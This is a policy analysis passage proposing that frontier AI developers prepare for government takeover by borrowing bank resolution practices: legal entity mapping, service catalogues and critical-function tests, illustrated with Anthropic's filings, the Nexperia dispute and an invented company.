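# Making AI developers ready for a government takeover: resolvability requirements and asset mapping

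## Bank resolution planning and the idea of a takeover-ready AI developer

Resolution is the procedure by which a public authority takes charge of a failing bank and keeps its vital services running. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments began to make large banks prepare for it while they were still healthy. The banks simplify their corporate structures, list the services that outsiders depend on, and keep records that an incoming official could use. A takeover-ready AI developer would have made comparable preparations for a government to take operational control of its systems. "Takeover" here means a state taking control, with or without buying the company, rather than AI systems seizing power.

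### Why ordinary bankruptcy suits a large bank badly

In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court stops creditors from collecting while an administrator spends months or years selling what the company owns and sharing out the proceeds. A furniture maker's suppliers can usually wait that long, but a bank's creditors include its depositors, who need their money when rent or payroll is due. Freezing their accounts would also frighten customers of other banks into withdrawing. By the time the administrator found a buyer, many of the customers who made the bank worth buying would have left.

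Before the financial crisis, the UK had no special procedure for failing banks. Officials feared contagion and lacked suitable tools, so they bailed out large banks with public money, according to *Planning to fail* (Smith, 2026), an account by the Bank of England's executive director for resolution. Parliament passed a temporary act in 2008 and a permanent one, the Banking Act, in 2009. Also in 2009, the G20 governments committed to ending "too big to fail", and in 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, issued an international standard for resolution regimes.

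A resolution often has to fit into a weekend, between the close of business on Friday and the opening of markets on Monday. The authority first decides that the bank is failing and that resolution is in the public interest, then picks a strategy. In a bail-in, it imposes losses on shareholders and converts some of the bank's debt into new shares, so that the same bank reopens with fresh capital. In a transfer, it sells the bank to a private buyer, or moves it into a temporary "bridge bank" under public ownership until a buyer appears. Smaller UK banks, generally those with assets of up to £25 billion, may instead go through a modified insolvency that pays insured depositors first. Cards and payments have to work by Monday. The Bank of England resolved the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 over a single weekend, according to its deputy governor Ramsden.

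Losses fall in the order insolvency law would set, and the UK adds a safeguard called "no creditor worse off". If creditors lose more in a resolution than they would have in insolvency, the Treasury compensates them and later recovers the money from the industry.

Almost none of this is possible without preparation. Nobody can work out over a weekend which of several hundred subsidiaries employs the people who run the payment system, or whether a software supplier may cancel its contract when the bank changes hands. Smith concludes from the events of 2023 that the authorities must plan and rehearse in advance, because a modern bank run can leave them only days to act.

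### Who plans, and who judges the plans

In the United States, large banking groups write their own resolution plans, also called living wills. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires them to submit these plans to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. Each plan describes a strategy for rapid and orderly resolution and has a public part and a confidential part. According to the Federal Reserve, the largest and most complex banks file every two years, other large banks file every three years, and the remaining filers submit abbreviated plans every three years.

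The two agencies review the plans together. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that they found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight largest American banking groups and 56 foreign ones. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had also fixed weaknesses in the derivatives sections of their 2023 plans. None of the eight has gone through resolution, so the agencies' findings are based on what the banks submitted.

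The FDIC runs a second scheme for the insured bank itself rather than the group that owns it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the agency introduced this rule in 2012 so that it could plan its work as receiver and estimate its losses. The rule covers insured banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026) would cut the filings back to the information that most directly helps the agency resolve a bank. Roland (2026), in *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*, puts the proposed new threshold at $100 billion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the proposal would also drop the public section and the requirement that a bank's board approve the submission, and the accountants KPMG add that the FDIC has excused all covered banks from filing in October 2026 and in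 2027. After more than a decade of reading these plans, the FDIC proposes to keep the basic facts about structure and operations and drop much of the rest. A similar duty for another industry should probably start from those facts.

In the EU's banking union, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the resolution plans for the largest banks, using information the banks supply.

The UK puts the burden of proof on the bank. Since 2019 the Bank of England has assessed resolvability, meaning the degree to which an authority could resolve a bank in practice, against three outcomes. A bank must:

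- "have adequate financial resources in the context of resolution";
- "be able to continue to do business through resolution and restructuring"; and
- be able to coordinate and communicate, internally and with authorities and markets, well enough to keep the process orderly.

Banks with £100 billion or more in retail deposits assess themselves against these outcomes, report to the regulator and publish a summary. The Bank of England then publishes its assessment of each bank, most recently in 2024. The outcomes on continuity and coordination would apply fairly directly to an AI developer, but the financial outcome applies less well because a solvent company has no shortfall to cover when the government takes it over.

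### What there would be to take over at an AI developer

An AI developer's central asset is a set of files. Training a model adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the model performs well, and the finished numbers are its weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model during or after training, and it often includes what an engineer needs to resume training from that point. Weights and checkpoints can exist in many copies at once, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals.

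A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models, and acknowledges that this benchmark moves. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, and says that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models. Bank rules avoid a moving benchmark by setting thresholds in pounds or dollars, which a bank can check against its own accounts. A readiness duty for AI developers would need an equivalent threshold, but there is no agreed one.

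### From conditions on release to ownership

A government can control a company in many ways without owning it. In 2024 some writers on AI policy argued that the US government would move toward "soft nationalization", adding controls over AI companies one at a time as its security concerns grew and taking full ownership only as a last resort. The possible controls ranged from reporting requirements and resident government liaisons to board seats and approval of executives. They thought full nationalization was unlikely because the companies were so large, their AI work was so entangled with their other businesses, and officials would fear losing the country's technical lead.

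That forecast has held up reasonably well. The government has gained influence piece by piece, although largely without legislation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The clearest example came on June 12, 2026, when the US commerce secretary issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the directive as a possible first step in bringing AI development under security policy. According to the Center for American Progress, the directive ended all public access to the models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

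The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out the likely American path in stages:

1. Visibility: reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. Conditional permission: government approval for certain deployments, and restrictions on who may use a model or release its weights.
3. Operational integration: classified development work, secure facilities, and computing capacity that the government directs.

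The government would nationalize developers only if it found these stages inadequate or a crisis occurred. The article places the United States well short of that point. It predicts that China will prefer "state steering" because Beijing can already shape its companies through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Seizing a lab might also drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

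US politicians are now debating government ownership of AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump said in June that the government might take equity stakes in them. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power.

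However, a government that owned half of a developer's shares might still be unable to run any of its models. It could run them without owning any shares if it had the weights, the passwords and a few dozen willing engineers. Imposing conditions on release requires even less of the state, which can do it by letter, as it did with the June directive. Takeover-readiness begins to matter when officials would have to operate, secure or stop the systems themselves.

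### The unpublished federal framework

The most developed American arrangement is at the lower end of this range. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the examination, and the main legal concern is whether the review would stay voluntary.

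The administration finished the framework in August and has not made it public. Most of what is known about its contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at White House meetings. By their account, the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During the review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that may see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare on October 13, reported no change. It listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has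 access to it and whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. The sequence of events gives some support to that label. OpenAI held back a launch two weeks after the government had acted against its rival, and went ahead with a broad release only after what Axios described as a green light from the administration. This is good evidence that the government influenced release dates, but not that it could run or shut down a model. Nothing in the arrangement's reported contents would prepare it to do so. The secure storage and access logs come closest, but they reportedly apply only during a 30-day review.

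### Does anyone require takeover-readiness?

No jurisdiction appears to require AI developers to prepare for a takeover. This is fairly certain for US federal law. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a federal approach based largely on voluntary benchmarks, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers. A related presidential memorandum of June 5 directs defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry on data center security. This would help in a takeover, but it is a task for the agencies rather than developers.

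The Institute for Security and Technology points to recent or pending state laws on frontier AI in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). None of them is known to require developers to prepare for a handover to the government, and no such duty is known in the EU, the UK or China, though these findings are tentative.

### A developer that is thriving and unwilling

An authority takes over a bank because it is failing, whereas a government might take over an AI developer that is thriving and objects to the takeover. Some proposals do resemble bank rescues. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) want the state to nationalize the two companies if investors abandon them. But insolvency is not among The Cairo Review's four triggers for deeper state control: a leap in dangerous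 capabilities, a government that has lost track of what a lab is doing, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock. Shareholders of a failing bank have little left to defend, and the "no creditor worse off" test can use what creditors would have received in insolvency as its baseline. A developer like Anthropic, whose annualized revenue Lichtenberg put at nearly $47 billion in May 2026, offers no such baseline. Its owners would have strong reasons to go to court. Its engineers could resign, and the people who hold the passwords might refuse to help. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use makes such a refusal less remote.

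Readiness therefore has to serve three aims. An authority may need to keep the systems running because hospitals, companies and government offices depend on them. It may need to secure them so that nobody copies the weights or tampers with a model during the handover. Or it may need to stop them. Bank resolution mostly concerns the first aim, and the three can conflict. Keeping a service running is easiest if the existing engineers retain wide access, while securing the weights means cutting that access quickly. Stopping a model requires knowing about every running copy, including those on a cloud provider's computers. A plan that depends on the chief executive's help works only if the chief executive cooperates, so the preparations have to be in place, and somebody outside the company has to have checked them, before any dispute begins.

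No published scheme seems to apply all the bank duties to AI developers. The counterparts in the table are invented examples, except where the last column notes a proposal or an existing practice. "Receiving authority" means the public body that would take control.

| What banks do | Counterpart at an AI developer | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the group so that each company's assets, staff and duties are clear and separable | Show which company owns the weights, employs the researchers and holds the computing contracts | Illustration |
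| Identify critical operations, and keep a catalogue of the services, staff and suppliers behind each | List the uses whose sudden end would harm outsiders, and the data centers, software and suppliers behind them | Illustration |
| Keep records of assets and where they are held | Keep a register of every known copy of weights and checkpoints, with its location, custodian and access rules | Illustration; the nearest practice is the access logging that Axios reported |
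| Retain key staff and write playbooks for the handover | Name the people who can train, run and safeguard the models, and write down what they know | Illustration |
| Keep access to payment and settlement systems during resolution | Arrange passwords, keys and a sealed emergency route, so that the receiving authority could operate or stop the systems | Illustration; Congress has a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act |
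| Produce information at short notice and rehearse a resolution | Report on models, computing and incidents on demand, and run exercises with the receiving authority | Illustration; voluntary pre-release testing exists |
| Hold enough cash and loss-absorbing debt to get through resolution | Set aside money and computing capacity for the weeks after a takeover | Illustration |
| File a plan with a public and a confidential part | Separate what the public may read from what only the receiving authority may hold | Illustration |

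## Legal entities: who owns, employs and contracts for what

A large company that the public knows by one name is usually a group of separate companies, or legal entities. Each can own property, hire people, sign contracts and go bankrupt on its own. An official who takes over "the company" therefore takes over particular entities, and gets only what those entities own or can demand from others. Regulators call the work of simplifying such a group legal entity rationalization. It has four steps:

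1. List every entity in the group, including dormant ones, with its owner and country.
2. Assign each business line, asset, employee and contract to one entity.
3. Look for mismatches, such as an entity that runs a service while a sister company employs the people who operate it.
4. Merge entities, move assets or contracts between them, and close the ones that do nothing. Where a move would cost too much, a written agreement between two entities may be enough.

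Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, is the usual example of what goes wrong without this work. Lehman managed its business by product line across the world, but courts handled its bankruptcy separately for each company and country. The New York parent managed the group's cash, so the administrators of the main London company took over thousands of staff and many open trades with little money to run them. They also depended on records and computer systems operated by sister companies, which now had their own administrators serving different creditors. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a government controlled the company that employs the engineers while a different company held the contract for the computers.

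### What American regulators ask of banks

The most detailed American version is the guidance that the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2019) wrote for the eight largest banking groups. Each bank writes its own criteria for organizing its entities and applies them to the whole group. The agencies expect those criteria to:

- make it easy to send money from the parent to the important subsidiaries, with clear lines of ownership and few holding companies in between;
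- let the bank sell, transfer or wind down parts of the business quickly enough to help, while the services behind those parts keep running;
- protect the insured bank from risks in the group's other companies; and
- keep complexity down and remove redundant or dormant entities.

The agencies set no target for the number of entities. In answers to banks' questions, they said that a bank may add entities if its criteria support this, and may treat many similar minor companies as one group. The bank may consider business needs but cannot put them ahead of resolution.

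A count of subsidiaries is therefore a poor measure of progress. A bank could close 200 empty shell companies and remain just as hard to resolve, or create one new company to employ all its shared staff and become easier to resolve. Even a large fall in the count since the living-will rules began would not prove that the rules caused it. Banks can also gain capital and operational benefits from simplifying their legal structure, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*.

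The 2019 guidance does not have the force of law, but the agencies judge plans against it. The Federal Reserve still listed it in June 2025, and the process continues, with the Federal Reserve releasing *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* in September 2026. In May 2026, Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks, abstained from the FDIC's vote on feedback to the largest banks, citing "fundamental issues" with the process (OCC, 2026). *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, reports that he doubts a real failure would follow any detailed plan and objects that some of the agencies' expectations come from guidance rather than statute.

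Gould's point about statute matters more for AI than for banking. A bank deals with its regulators constantly and has good reason to follow their advice. A developer that expects to fight a takeover in court has much less reason to do so, so an AI version of these criteria would probably have to be written into law.

### Could someone separate a part and run it?

The agencies also want each bank to identify parts of its business that it could sell during a resolution. For each part, the bank names the executives responsible, estimates how long a sale would take and lists the obstacles. It then works out how the sale would affect its finances, its remaining businesses and its critical operations, meaning the services that outsiders depend on.

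A bank must also be able to fill a "data room", the collection of documents a prospective buyer examines, with separate accounts for the business, a valuation and an assessment of legal risks. The agencies first proposed that banks keep a data room permanently active for every part they might sell. After a commenter objected to the cost, they asked only that banks be able to fill one promptly, and planned to test this by requesting selected documents by a deadline. Federal Reserve and FDIC staff added that a table of contents would not be enough.

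That compromise would also suit an AI developer, because a permanently open file on its most sensitive contracts and assets would attract thieves, and a developer that had never assembled one might need weeks to start.

Separability also affects how much of a company a government would have to take. Suppose officials wanted only the group that trains the most capable models and would leave the consumer chat app with its owners. The app would stop working unless that group had a contract to supply it with models. The two halves would also have to divide the computers, and some engineers probably work for both. If nobody had worked this out in advance, officials might have to take the whole company to get the part they wanted.

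### What public documents show about AI developers

Anthropic has disclosed the most recent legal detail because it is preparing to list its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, names the company as Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation. The company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

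Owning most of Anthropic's shares does not give control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Under the structure planned for the listing, a separate company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The special shares that carry these powers have no right to profits. A government that bought every share on the market would own most of the value, but could neither choose most of the board nor outvote the founders. To take control, it would need a legal power to override these arrangements.

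*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts attached to the filing, the chip supplier Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary rather than to the parent. In March, the parent agreed with Broadcom on up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, which cover the subsidiary's quarterly fees in place of cash. An authority in charge of the parent alone would have the debt, but would have to act through the subsidiary to use the lease.

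*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* reports that the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Rijo also lists financing agreements with Amazon Web Services and Google, and an exhibit naming Anthropic's subsidiaries. That exhibit would help an outsider begin the first step, but such lists usually give little more than names and places of incorporation. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the price of each group of chips and the capacity measures behind Amazon's funding. US rules let a company withhold terms that are confidential and not material to investors, but an official trying to keep the servers running might need some of them.

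Other important contracts have come to light through Anthropic's suppliers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary for investors, describes a reported contract, revealed in a SpaceX filing, under which Anthropic buys computing power for $1.25 billion a month from xAI, a division of SpaceX and a direct competitor. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026), either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and an emergency move to other computers would cost an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. Both accounts predate Anthropic's public filing, so the terms may have changed. If they still hold, a government running Anthropic would depend partly on a competitor that could stop supplying computing power within three months.

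The companies that contract with customers and employ staff are easier to identify, but only partly. American schools contract with the parent, according to Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, but other customers may contract with a different company. In March, Anthropic announced plans for 200 more jobs in Dublin by 2027, some in engineering, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). An authority would need to know whether the American parent or an Irish company employs those engineers, because that affects whose instructions they must follow and which country's employment law protects them.

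The other leading developers raise different problems:

- **OpenAI** reorganized in October 2025, placing its business in a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Microsoft kept long-term rights to use its models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.
- **xAI** is part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. An order naming xAI might have to be addressed to a company that also launches rockets.
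- **Google DeepMind** is part of Google. Its staff and computers are mixed in with those of a much larger business, so drawing a boundary around it would be harder than finding its legal name.

Ownership of the weights is the hardest thing for outsiders to establish at all four developers. It depends on employment contracts that assign staff's work to one company or another, agreements between group companies, and licenses to partners. Companies seldom publish these documents. It is also unclear how far copyright protects weights, so a developer's legal claim may rest mainly on trade-secret law and possession of the files.

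### A worked example

Suppose an invented developer, Quillon, has four companies. Once its lawyers have completed the first two steps, they have this matrix:

| Company | Weights | Staff | Compute contracts | Customer contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quillon Inc. (US parent) | Owns all the older models | Executives, lawyers and security team | None | US customers |
| Quillon Compute LLC (US) | None | Data center engineers | All American cloud contracts and chip leases | None |
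| Quillon Research Ltd (UK) | Owns the newest model | Most of the researchers | One training cluster in Britain | None |
| Quillon Europe Ltd (Ireland) | May run the models under license | Sales and support | None | Customers outside the US |

The US government orders Quillon Inc. to hand over all the weights it owns. Quillon Inc. can comply fully and honestly by delivering only the older models. The newest model, presumably the one the government wanted, belongs to Quillon Research and is on computers that Quillon Research rents. Even the older models are of limited use at first, because Quillon Compute holds the contracts for the machines that run them.

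A better-drafted order would name the parent and all its subsidiaries. That should cover Quillon Compute, which is American, but it might not be enough for Quillon Research, which is British. The parent owns Quillon Research and can normally replace its directors, but under British law they owe their duties to their own company. A British court would not automatically enforce an American order, and the British government might want the model to stay where it is.

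Quillon could fix much of this beforehand. It could transfer the newest model to the parent, though that might trigger a tax bill, and give the parent a contractual right to take over the British cluster. It could leave Quillon Europe alone, since merging it into another company would disturb customers without giving the authority anything it needed. However, these changes would favour some governments over others. Moving the model to the American parent, for example, would make an American takeover easier and a British one harder. Completing the matrix gives no government that advantage, so it seems a safer duty to impose first.

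### Nexperia and the limits of a court order

The Dutch government faced a similar problem at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and has subsidiaries in China. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics ministry issued an order that, together with an Amsterdam court ruling, restricted Wingtech's control of Nexperia's companies outside China. The ministry has since suspended its order, but the ruling remains in force, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Much of the available detail comes from Chinese state media relaying Wingtech's statements, so it leans toward Wingtech's side of the dispute.

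Outside China, the measures achieved their immediate purpose. Wingtech told investors that the overseas company no longer followed its instructions. Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 fell 94% from a year earlier.

The Dutch company stopped sending its Chinese operations wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, according to Nexperia China's top executive at a product launch in Shanghai, the company was mass-producing chips on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months later. The executive had good reason to present the recovery favourably, but a subsidiary that launches its own products after its parent has cut off its supplies is clearly not under the parent's operational control.

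Chinese courts then made it harder for the Dutch company to exercise its ownership rights. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, and the authorities also froze Nexperia's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (Global Times, 2026). *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nexperia said the seizures would not affect its daily operations. Wingtech is also seeking 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) in damages from Nexperia and other defendants for carrying out or helping to enforce the Dutch measures, according to *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026).

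In November 2026 the Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions, including an order that Wingtech and related parties withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). More than a year after the first order, the two countries' courts were still issuing conflicting instructions to the same group.

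An AI developer's foreign subsidiary would be in a stronger position than Nexperia China if it had a copy of the weights, suitable computers and a few capable engineers, because it could keep operating the same day rather than spend months replacing a supply of wafers. A subsidiary that employed only salespeople would be in a weaker position, with little means of resisting a takeover. The matrix should therefore record whether each foreign company could run a model by itself. It should also identify the people there whom an authority would need, because Wingtech's lawsuit suggests that those who carry out a takeover order can face claims in another country.

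### Whether a small group needs this rule

Banks acquired their complex structures over decades of mergers, and a young AI company might reasonably object that it has nothing comparable to simplify. Before the public filing, PitchBook described Anthropic as "a single corporate entity", in contrast to OpenAI. That is not literally correct, since a subsidiary holds the Broadcom lease, but the objection has some merit. If a developer has a dozen companies, its lawyers can probably chart them in a day, and requiring it to eliminate dormant entities would achieve very little.

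The harder problems involve intellectual property and partners' rights. Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's models. Amazon and Google both fund Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and strategic partners hold most of its non-voting shares. A developer can easily merge two of its own subsidiaries, but it needs a partner's consent to cancel that partner's rights. A partner that already has a usable copy of the weights (a subject for the weights register) could keep running the model whatever happened to the developer.

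A rule for AI developers could therefore require less restructuring than the bank guidance and more disclosure about contracts. Each developer would keep the entity matrix up to date and list every agreement that another party could end, or use to claim new rights, if a government took control. New agreements would include a clause keeping them in force under the receiving authority. Existing ones would be harder to change, because a cloud provider or chip supplier could demand something in return. Google is the main exception to this lighter approach. It would have to show how to separate its AI work from the rest of the company, and the banks' separability test fits that problem well.

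## Critical operations and the services they depend on

An official who takes over a company on a Friday evening has to decide which activities must continue on Monday. The entity matrix shows which company owns each asset, but not which activities outsiders depend on or what keeps those activities going. Banks work out both in advance by identifying their critical functions and tracing each one to the software, people, buildings and contracts it depends on.

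### How regulators decide what is critical

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) set out the usual test in guidance for the largest international banks, *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013). An activity is a critical function if the bank provides it to outsiders and its sudden failure would probably do them material harm, spread trouble to other firms or shake general confidence. Authorities apply the test in three steps:

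1. They estimate the impact: who relies on the activity, and how quickly an interruption would hurt them. Harm to only a few customers generally does not count, even if it is severe.
2. They examine the supply: how many other firms offer the same thing, whether those firms would want the extra customers, and how long switching would take.
3. They look at the particular bank. An activity can be critical at a bank that serves half the market and unimportant at one that serves a hundredth of it.

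Payments are clearly a critical operation. Long-term lending is a less clear case, because customers may not feel its loss for some time and other lenders could replace it in the meantime.

The main concern is a bank's critical functions, which the Single Resolution Board's *Guidance on the Critical Function Report* distinguishes from core business lines, the important sources of revenue or profit. An activity can be both. The FSB treats criticality as a matter of degree and warns customers not to assume that authorities will protect every critical function in a resolution.

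Critical functions depend on critical shared services. A shared service is critical if its sudden failure would bring down or seriously impede a critical function, whether an internal unit, a sister company or an outside supplier provides it. Information technology usually qualifies. The FSB gives facilities management as a counterexample. A bank needs someone to look after its buildings, but the service is not critical if the bank can easily hire another firm to do it. Later FSB guidance defines operational continuity as the ability to keep critical shared services going.

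### From function to contract

The Single Resolution Board's *Operational Guidance on Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2025) describes the mapping in enough detail to follow step by step. It explains what the Board expects of banks, but it is not legally binding.

A bank first lists its services in levels. "Finance", for example, contains treasury, which contains liquidity management. The bank then assesses each service. A service is critical only if interrupting it would prevent or seriously impede a critical function, and the bank could not find a replacement of comparable scope, cost and quality before that function suffered. A replacement that would normally be a poor choice may be good enough in a resolution.

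Next, the bank links each critical function to everything it depends on. Suppose a bank treats card payments as a critical function. Card payments need a service that approves transactions, which a sister company runs with 12 engineers, two rented data centers, and software licensed from an outside supplier. Once the bank has written down these dependencies, its lawyers can see that the license lets the supplier cancel if the bank changes hands, and they can renegotiate that clause while the bank is healthy.

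The results go into a service catalogue, a searchable record of who provides each service, to whom, at what cost and under which contract. Three other records support it:

- a contract repository with at least 25 fields per contract, including the notice period, the events that allow early termination and the name of an alternative supplier;
- an inventory of assets with eight fields, including the owner, the location and the arrangements for keeping access in resolution; and
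- a staff database with seven fields, including each person's legal employer, the companies that person serves and a possible replacement.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets the rules. Its *Ensuring operational continuity in resolution* (2021) calls for much the same catalogue. Banks must update it at least once a year, or promptly after a material change, and be able to search it and extract information for the resolution authority. They must also be able to describe what would happen to each critical service if the Bank of England used its resolution powers, and to change their arrangements if the outcome would be unsatisfactory. The text took effect in January 2023, and the Prudential Regulation Authority lists it as the current version.

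### How well financial firms keep such records

Service catalogues are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy. The best public evidence comes from a related duty under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which since January 2025 has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and the functions those contracts support. The EU's three financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), ran a voluntary trial beforehand and presented the results at the *ESAs workshop on DORA dry run lessons learnt and data quality* (2024).

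In July and August 2024, 1,039 firms submitted registers. The authorities discarded 92 that failed basic technical checks, such as whether files were named correctly, and ran 116 data checks on the remaining 947. Only about 60 registers (6.5%) passed every check. Half of the others failed fewer than five, and the worst failed 43.

The pass rate makes the registers look worse than they were. One wrong code among thousands of entries was enough to stop a register from passing every check, and only about 2.5% of the data points failed. Firms also took part on a best-efforts basis, and the authorities later told them they could disregard certain failures. However, the checks tested the format of entries more than their accuracy. They caught missing fields and invalid codes but could not detect a supplier that a firm had left out.

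Firms rated 14,768 of their 18,387 reported functions (80%) as critical. DORA's definition is broader than the FSB's because it includes harm to the firm itself, and some firms may have reported their most important functions first. Still, a list with so many critical functions is little help to an official choosing what to rescue first. An AI developer's list would also need to rank its functions, for example by how many hours an interruption could last before causing serious harm.

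Official filing began in 2025, and it also had data problems that often forced firms to submit again, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Observations from testing of RoI reporting to the ESAs* (2025). Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, published a guide to common errors, *Guidance for correction of most frequent issues identified in the submitted Registers* (2025). AFME, the banks' trade association, put much of the blame on the authorities. Its *DORA Register of Information* (2025) complains that national regulators wanted different file formats, that error messages were vague, and that some regulators rejected a file at the first problem without checking the rest. AFME represents the firms that had to file, but the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* lends its complaints some support, reporting that the central bank has since made its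 error messages more specific and now displays several errors at once.

For 2026 the European Banking Authority added a review of the registers' content. According to the Central Bank of Ireland, the review would flag entries such as a supplier named "not applicable" or a company code containing "DUMMY". Such entries had presumably passed the earlier checks. The authorities do not seem to have published a pass rate for 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to tell how much the registers have improved.

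Although the registers were imperfect, the European Supervisory Authorities could use them, taken together, to decide which technology suppliers needed direct oversight, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that they chose 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2025), argued that the list omitted companies that might meet the criteria, and pointed to outages at other providers, including one on the day the list was published.

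A few faulty registers make little difference when hundreds of firms name the same supplier. But if the map of a single AI developer omits a supplier, there are no other firms' registers to make up for the omission, and that supplier's failure may stop the service.

### Applying the test to an AI developer

A developer's most plausible critical function is giving hospitals, government offices and infrastructure operators access to its models. Whether that access is critical depends on how the customer uses it. A hospital could go a week without a model that tidies up letters, but not without one that helps sort emergency patients. Some customers could switch to a rival's model by changing a few lines of software, which is easier than moving a bank account, but they would still have to test the replacement, and the rival would need spare computing capacity. If a government took over several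 developers at once, there might be no rival left to switch to. The FSB similarly warns that a substitute available when one bank fails may not be available in a wider crisis.

A developer may not know who depends on it. If a hospital uses the model through a software vendor, the developer's records may show only the vendor. DORA's registers avoid this problem because financial firms list their suppliers, so supervisors could combine the entries to see which firms rely on a particular developer.

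European officials are paying more attention to that reliance. In a November 2026 paper, the European Central Bank warned that dependence on a few AI providers could amplify risks across the financial system (reported in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*). In December, officials in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers would probably come under DORA oversight (reported in Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). Hospitals and power companies would need similar registers before anyone could trace their reliance the same way.

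The bank test can miss safeguards because it treats a shared service as critical only if losing it would stop or seriously impede a critical function. If the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons fails, the model may keep working normally for ordinary customers. An AI version of the test therefore also needs to treat a service as critical if losing it would leave a function running in a dangerous state.

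The table applies this amended test to five operations. The classifications are illustrations, and no regulator appears to have made its own.

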